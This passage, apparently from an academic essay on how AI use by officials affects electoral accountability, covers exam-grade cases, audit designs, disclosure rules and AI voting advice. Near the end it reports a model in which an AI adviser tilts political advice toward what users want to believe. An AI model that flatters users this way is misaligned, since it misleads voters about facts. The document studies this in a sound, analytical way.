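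Scotland is a better test because it voted sooner. Its exam authority lowered about 125,000 results, and the government reversed the reductions a week later. John Swinney, the education secretary, survived a vote of no confidence. In the Scottish Parliament election nine months later, his party gained a seat and he kept his own. Scots can vote in these elections from 16, so most of the affected pupils were eligible. But they were a small part of the electorate, they had got their grades back, and the campaign was mostly about independence and the pandemic.

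English voters had to wait until July 2024 for a general election. The Conservatives lost heavily after five years of other crises, but Williamson won his seat.

### Why the results settle so little

The table shows how seldom an election followed soon after an official explanation of the failure.

| Automated decisions | Began | Main official report | General elections in between | First general election after the report |
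|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | December 2020 | 2017 | March 2021: prime minister's party first, one seat gained |
| Australian welfare debts | 2015 | July 2023 | 2016, 2019, 2022 | May 2025: responsible parties already in opposition, lost again |
| Scottish exam grades | August 2020 | October 2020 | None | May 2021: governing party first, one seat gained |
| English exam grades | August 2020 | March 2021 | None | July 2024: governing party lost heavily |

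Australia held three elections before voters had a full account of Robodebt. For most of that time, they knew at best that people were complaining about it.

Party loyalty hides much of any reaction voters had. A Conservative voter in Williamson's constituency could punish him for the exam grades only by helping another party's candidate win. In the Swedish and Dutch elections, people voted for party lists, so each vote combined a judgement of one minister with judgements of everyone else on the list.

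The known cases are also unrepresentative. Kristersson volunteered that he used AI, presumably because he didn't expect it to hurt him much politically. Oliver's case became known because he made an absurd mistake. If voters forgive Kristersson and vote out Oliver, that will not show how they would treat an ordinary councillor who quietly lets AI write most of his letters. The automated failures that came to light were large enough to attract journalists and lawyers, while systems that wrongly refuse a few people a year may never become an election issue.

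### A better test

A stronger study would compare officials whose AI use became public shortly before an election with officials whose equally extensive use became public shortly afterwards. Voters could react to the AI use only in the first group. But the timing of the disclosure would have to be unrelated to the officials' chances of winning. Campaigns save damaging stories about rivals for the last weeks of a close race, so a simple comparison of news reports would find that officials exposed before the election do badly even if voters don't care about AI.

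A lottery would solve this problem, as it did for the Brazilian corruption audits. An independent auditor could examine the AI records of many mayors and publish the reports in random order, half before the election and half after it. The records should cover a period before the audits were announced, because mayors who expected an inspection might change their habits. They should also come from the AI systems' logs, not from a detector.

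Researchers would then need to analyse users and non-users separately. Suppose mayors whose reports show heavy use lose an average of 6 points compared with the previous election if the reports come out before the vote, and 2 points if they come out after it. Publishing before the vote therefore lowers their result by 4 points. Mayors whose reports show little use gain 1 point if the reports come out before the vote and lose 1 point if they come out after it, so publishing before the vote raises their result by 2 points. If one mayor in three is a heavy user, the average effect of publishing before the vote is zero, even though voters are responding to both kinds of report.

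The study would have to be large. If mayors' vote shares typically vary by 10 points from one election to the next, researchers would need about 175 heavy users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point penalty. If one mayor in three is a heavy user, they would have to audit about 1,050 mayors. If only half of the voters who would react to the reports heard about them, the penalty would shrink to 1.5 points and the study would need four times as many mayors. There are far too few national leaders for such a study, but some countries have thousands of mayors.

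Mayors who decide not to run again should stay in the analysis and count as having left office. Otherwise the study would miss cases like Asscher's, in which a politician withdraws before voters can reject him. The auditor could also record whether mayors corrected the AI's drafts or sent them out unread. This would help show whether voters punish only the careless users, in which case re-election still rewards effort, or punish both groups equally, in which case a mayor gets no credit for checking everything.

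Researchers could also study automated failures by comparing people a system investigated with similar people it didn't. Many systems give each person a risk score and investigate everyone above a cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so matching their scores to turnout records and surveys could help measure how a wrongful accusation affects whether people vote and whom they support. This would miss the reactions of people who only read about the failure, who usually far outnumber its victims.

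## Which signals and rules could restore accountability

Voters can judge how officials use AI only if they learn about it before they vote, so one remedy is to make officials disclose it. Voters could also rely more on work that AI can't do for officials, treat officials' handling of AI as a skill in its own right, or use AI to check on them. Officials could evade most of these remedies, and some of the remedies would give officials less reason to work.

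### Current disclosure rules

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, has published non-binding guidelines on AI, with transparency and human oversight among the main recommendations (IPU, 2024). Under the IPU's *Ethical principles*, parliaments should label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used, and store data continuously so that auditors can examine it.

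The US House of Representatives adopted an AI policy in September 2024. According to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, staff need a manager's approval before they use AI for letters to constituents or a member's talking points. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that current House guidance forbids staff to give a chatbot sensitive information about constituents, make deepfakes, or use AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. None of these rules requires an office to disclose that AI wrote a letter or speech. Neither chamber has published its policy (FedScoop, 2026), so voters can't easily check the rules.

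In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment's summary still contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna said that most staff use AI, and her office had broken no House rule. Staff who break the rules can in theory lose their jobs or go to prison, but nobody quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer knew of a case of formal discipline. Most of the staff it interviewed didn't know the rules. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told Congress that staff at every training session she gives on Capitol Hill say they don't know the rules either, and asked for $1 million to set up an office to train them.

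The House has been stricter with the bodies that support it. The Committee on House Administration (2024) required the Library of Congress and three other bodies to disclose publicly what they use AI for. Representative Bill Foster introduced a bill in December 2025 that would make federal officials label AI-generated content and name the method, but congress.wiki lists no progress since.

The UK Parliament relies on advice, and its *Artificial intelligence guidance for Members* is for those who want to use AI safely. According to a minuted Commons answer in Westminster Brief, the guidance is based on keeping a person involved when AI does the work. In *Legislative Drafting*, the MP Nick Smith (2026), answering for the commission that runs the House of Commons, said that House staff can use Microsoft's Copilot when they help MPs draft bills and amendments, and that nobody records whether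 or when they do. The government told Parliament in February 2026 that it doesn't collect data on how many of its answers to written questions AI helped to research or draft.

Even the IPU's label would give voters little information about ability, because an official who corrected his grammar with AI and one who never read the AI's draft could both carry it. Once 95 in 100 officials use AI, the label mainly helps voters identify the five who don't. Labels can also mislead. In the consultants' study of disclaimers that Campaigns & Elections reported, many viewers missed the disclaimer in small type, and trust fell measurably when the type was larger, so type size partly determined how much the disclaimer hurt the candidate.

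A better label would state what the AI did and what the official did with the result, for example that AI drafted a speech from the councillor's notes and she rewrote half of it. But officials often gain by concealing AI use, and detectors can't show who did the thinking, so such a label would need records to support it.

### Disclosing AI use and disclosing effort

If voters knew exactly how much AI had added to an official's work, the informativeness of his output in the worked example would rise from 0.14 to 0.20. If elections also depend on popularity shocks, the pull on effort would rise from 0.29 to 0.40, because voters give the official more credit for a good result when they know it didn't come from a better AI system. Both figures were 0.50 without AI. Disclosure can't restore differences between officials that AI has removed from the work.

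Disclosing effort works differently, because it can make the mayor work less. In Holmström's model, he works to avoid looking less able than he is. If voters can see him take Fridays off, they think no worse of his ability, so he loses that reason to work. In the simplest version, voters gain nothing in return, since they had already guessed his effort correctly. They do gain if effort varies in ways they can't predict. If that variation is half as large as the variation from luck, seeing effort raises informativeness without AI from 0.40 to 0.50, which helps voters choose better officials, although those officials work less.

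A full record of AI use would show both that AI wrote the draft and that the mayor spent four minutes on it.

Voters might still make the mayor work if they reward effort for its own sake. Blumenthal and Nunnari (2026), in *Reciprocity and Democratic Accountability*, model a voter who does this. He keeps the incumbent if

A + η(a − f)B ≥ C

where A and C are the expected abilities of the incumbent and the challenger, a is the incumbent's effort, f is the effort the voter considers fair, B is what office is worth to the incumbent, and η is the strength of the voter's reciprocity, or his wish to repay good treatment with good and bad with bad. If η is 0.5 and B is 1, one unit of effort above the fair level makes up for half a unit of ability.

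When this voter can see effort, the official can no longer work to look able, but he can work to earn the voter's gratitude. Blumenthal and Nunnari prove that greater transparency about effort makes him work harder if and only if

η > k/B

where k is how much an extra unit of output raises the voter's estimate of his ability. The model doesn't include AI, but the worked example supplies values for k. It is 0.50 without AI and 0.29 when AI hides half of ability and contributes unpredictably. AI therefore lowers the reciprocity needed by about two-fifths, because the incentive that transparency destroys was already weak.

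Transparency's effect on selection depends on how much work voters consider fair. If reciprocity is strong enough and officials do less than the fair amount, transparency improves both effort and selection. If officials do more than that, voters keep some less able ones out of gratitude. Demanding more from officials suspected of leaving everything to AI can reduce effort. In the model, officials who already fall short of expectations work less when expectations rise, because re-election has become unlikely.

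Nobody knows how large η is for voters judging an official's use of AI. Readers in Rae's study thought people who used AI were less hard-working, but they weren't choosing whom to keep in office.

### Revealing actions or consequences

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat describes a different danger. When people can see an agent's action but not its consequences, an agent who wants to look able may ignore what he privately knows and do what they expect of an able person. AI could make this worse by giving everyone the same expectations.

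Suppose a town's AI system recommends one of two contractors and is right 80% of the time. Able mayors spot every mistake and overrule the system only then, in 20% of cases. Weak mayors can't spot mistakes and overrule it at random, in 30% of cases. If half of mayors are able, a voter who learns only that the mayor overruled the system should lower the estimated chance that the mayor is able from 50% to 40%. An able mayor who knows the system is wrong then has a reason to follow it anyway. If the voter also learns that the mayor's choice was right, the estimate should instead rise to 77%, so the mayor gains by correcting the mistake.

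Publishing how often officials overrule AI could therefore make them follow its advice too often. Almog's freelancers followed good advice too seldom when others could see how often they took it. In both cases, people did what would look good. Publishing the results of officials' decisions gives them a better incentive, and a rule could delay the release of AI records until those results are known. That works for road repairs, but the results of a pension reform may not be known until the official has retired.

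### Signals AI can't easily supply

Some signals give voters information about an official even if he discloses nothing about his use of AI. They differ in how closely they resemble the work of the office.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How an official gets round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscripted questioning | Whether he understands decisions made in his name | Evasion, or not turning up | Preparation time for both sides |
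| Live debate | Quick thinking and composure | Memorised lines | Careful but slow speakers lose |
| Recorded votes | Values | Absence, or hiding behind the party | More pandering |
| Budgets | Priorities | Optimistic forecasts | Few voters can read them |
| Long track record | Ability and conduct | Claiming a predecessor's successes | Newcomers have none |

Unscripted questioning tests skills close to those a minister's job requires, if the questioner knows the subject and can follow up. A minister who has to explain why his department chose one pension formula over another can't rely for long on a briefing he didn't understand. The exchange is weaker evidence of the questioner's own ability. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his subcommittee had used AI to help generate questions for lawmakers to ask at a hearing. A legislator who reads out such a question shows little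 of his own understanding until he has to respond to the answer.

Televised debates mostly reward skill at performing. If a debate reflects ability, luck, and a talent for performing that varies twice as much as either, its informativeness about ability is 0.25. That is better than the 0.14 for AI-assisted work, but only if voters allow for the performing talent. If they mistake it for ability, parties have a reason to nominate entertainers. Debates are also more relevant to legislators, whose job includes debating, than to mayors, who seldom have to win quick arguments.

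Budgets and votes are part of the job itself. AI can write a case for more buses and another for lower taxes, but the mayor has to choose between them. A recorded vote also commits the official, though under strict party discipline it reveals more about the party's values than the member's. Budgets and votes don't show much about competence unless voters can also see whether the money achieved anything.

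A long record can make up for weak signals. When AI hides half of ability and contributes unpredictably, voters can learn as much from six pieces of work as they used to learn from one unaided piece, provided that luck and AI's contribution vary independently from one piece to the next. But if the official has the same unusually good system all along, its contribution never averages out, and informativeness can't exceed one-third however long the record is. To learn more, voters would have to see how he did with a different system, or know how good his system was.

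### The official as a manager of AI

If AI does much of an official's drafting and analysis, a large part of his job is deciding what to give it and checking its work. Voters could try to screen directly for skill at this, which resembles the politician's oversight of bureaucrats in Slough's model.

The first part of the skill is knowing what to check. If an AI system makes mistakes in 2% of cases and a wrong parking permit does £20 of harm, each unchecked permit carries an expected loss of 40p, and reading it may not be worth anyone's time. If a wrongful eviction does £20,000 of harm, the expected loss is £400. A mayor who checks both equally is managing badly, even if his office can truthfully announce that a human reviews everything. He should also make some decisions himself, such as which of two districts loses its library, because they depend on values that voters elected him to apply.

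Once AI is usually right, voters can learn more about how well officials check its work from the errors in its drafts than from the finished work. Suppose, as before, that an able mayor's office catches three-quarters of the errors and a weak mayor's catches half. An auditor examines 400 drafts and finds that the AI made eight mistakes. If the office caught six, the chance that the mayor is able rises from 50% to 74%. If it caught only four, the chance falls to 24%. Checking 400 drafts to find eight mistakes is expensive. Planting eight harmless errors would be cheaper, and any the office missed could be withdrawn before reaching the public.

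Such a test measures the whole office, but a mayor who hires careful people and gives them time to check deserves some credit for the result. Congressional offices already differ widely in how they manage AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office lets staff use it to streamline work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches, and holds unannounced spot checks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A former senior Republican staffer described his office as "a free-for-all". Voters could learn something from these differences if they could see them.

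An official can manage an AI system well and still use it for bad ends. A mayor who carefully checks every tender may still have told the system to favour his friend's firm, so voters also need to know what he told it to do. It is also unclear whether someone who is good at catching errors in drafts will make good decisions during a flood, when there may be no draft to check.

### Records, audits and named responsibility

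To judge an official as a manager of AI, voters or somebody acting for them would need to know five things about an important decision:

- who chose the AI system and set its standing instructions
- what the office asked it to do in this case
- what it produced, and what a person changed
- who approved the final version
- what happened afterwards, including complaints and corrections.

The IPU's advice on traceability covers much of this. The Commons doesn't record whether its staff use Copilot, so it couldn't supply even the second item.

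Officials could get around a rule requiring logs by using private accounts. One Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had put years of messages into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters. Officials could also keep their instructions vague, as people did in Köbis and colleagues' experiments when they wanted a machine to cheat for them. An auditor should therefore compare the logs with results. If a backlog of complaints disappears in a week, the auditor can call some of the people who complained.

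Logs also contain private information about constituents, and an official who expects to see his questions in a newspaper may stop asking naive but useful ones. It would be safer to let an independent auditor read the logs and publish only findings, such as how many serious errors the office caught. Voters would see less detail and would have to trust the auditor.

Random audits can affect officials' behaviour without reaching every official. Suppose an official would give up 2 points of the vote to avoid the effort of checking the AI's work properly, and a bad report would lose him 10 points. He will check if the chance of an audit before the election is above one in five. If only half of the voters who would react to the report hear about it, the chance has to be above two in five. The weak results of many information campaigns suggest that publicity could matter as much as the audit.

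Naming a responsible person is the easiest of these rules to adopt. Smith explained that a member of the Commons takes responsibility for a draft bill or amendment by presenting or tabling it, whoever or whatever helped to write it. Il Sole 24 Ore's *In the House of Commons* reports that Italy's Chamber of Deputies has adopted guidelines under which AI supports human judgement and people must verify what it generates. Voters learn nothing about officials' ability from such rules, but the rules support electoral control by making it harder for officials to blame the software.

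An official could get around this by naming a junior clerk who approves 300 decisions a day. The record should therefore name both the person who approved the decision and the elected official who decided how much time that person had.

### AI advice for voters

Few voters will read audit findings or budgets, but they could ask an AI system what is in them. The nearest evidence concerns a simpler task, choosing a party. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) used survey data on 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. The data covered their positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them. Atkinson and Saproza gave this information to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but no personal details such as age or education, and asked which party each person should vote for.

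They compared its advice with a simple formula that uses experts' ratings of the parties. A party's score is

−Σ w|x − z|

where x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's and w is the issue's importance to the voter. The best match is the party with the score closest to zero. If a voter and a party are two points apart on an issue of importance 5 and three points apart on one of importance 2, the party scores −16.

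Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. Its choice was closer to voters' views than the party they had voted for in just over half of cases, and further away in about 12%. The improvement was 43% larger for the least politically interested voters than for the most interested, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

The improvement over actual votes is less impressive than it sounds. Advice based only on these three issues should usually score better on them than actual votes, which also reflect other issues, the candidates and the parties' records. The comparison with the expert formula is fairer, and it revealed a serious bias. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% under the formula, and the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. Atkinson and Saproza couldn't establish why. A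 widely used AI system repeats the same error across many voters, whereas individual voters' errors may partly cancel out. If one voter in ten followed Gemini's advice rather than the formula's, the AfD's vote share would be about one percentage point higher, which is more than the margin that decided Sweden's 2026 election.

Choosing a party by its positions is also easier than judging an incumbent. Gemini's task didn't include checking whether a mayor had kept his promises or whether a good result was luck. If voters used AI only to match positions, they would choose officials for their stated values and give them no more reason to work hard.

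A further problem is that voters who ask an AI system about an official's record usually hope for a particular answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a system that has more information than the user and aims both to be accurate and to leave the user feeling well served. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who underestimate this tilt take flattery for information, and their political preferences begin to distort their beliefs about the facts. Users who expect the tilt can correct for it, but they still learn less because the system's answers vary less with the truth.

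The distortion does the most harm when a person's preferences and beliefs conflict. For example, a voter may like the mayor but have begun to suspect that he overpaid a contractor, and her vote might change. In the model, better-informed users get less tilted and more informative advice. This seems to contradict Atkinson and Saproza's finding that the least interested voters gained most, but they gave Gemini only positions on issues, with no party preference it could cater to. In a real conversation, earlier exchanges may reveal whom the voter supports.

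Egorov and Sonin also show how to test for this. A researcher can separately vary the preferences and prior beliefs that a user states, and work out from the answers how strongly the advice responds to the facts. A newspaper or election authority could run this test before a campaign, using questions about real officials.

### Cheaper monitoring against cheaper imitation

AI makes it easier to imitate good work, but also easier to compare thousands of contracts or check an official's speeches against his votes. To bring informativeness in the worked example back from 0.14 to 0.50, monitoring would have to supply a second, independent signal with an informativeness of about 0.45, nearly as high as that of the official's work before AI.

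Restoring accountability seems possible for a mayor, who signs contracts, sets budgets and repairs roads. If a road costs five times the usual price, an AI system can flag it for an inspector. Restoring accountability is much less likely for a backbench legislator who follows the party line. Most of what he produces is text, his votes reveal little about him, and in Britain freedom of information law doesn't cover his office.

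The information also has to reach enough people at once, as the Facebook advertisements in Mexico did in places where they targeted most of the electorate. A voter who asks a chatbot about her mayor can't tell whether her neighbours know what she learned. If a local newspaper used AI to analyse the town's contracts, checked the results and published them, it would probably affect the election more than if voters received the same analysis one at a time.
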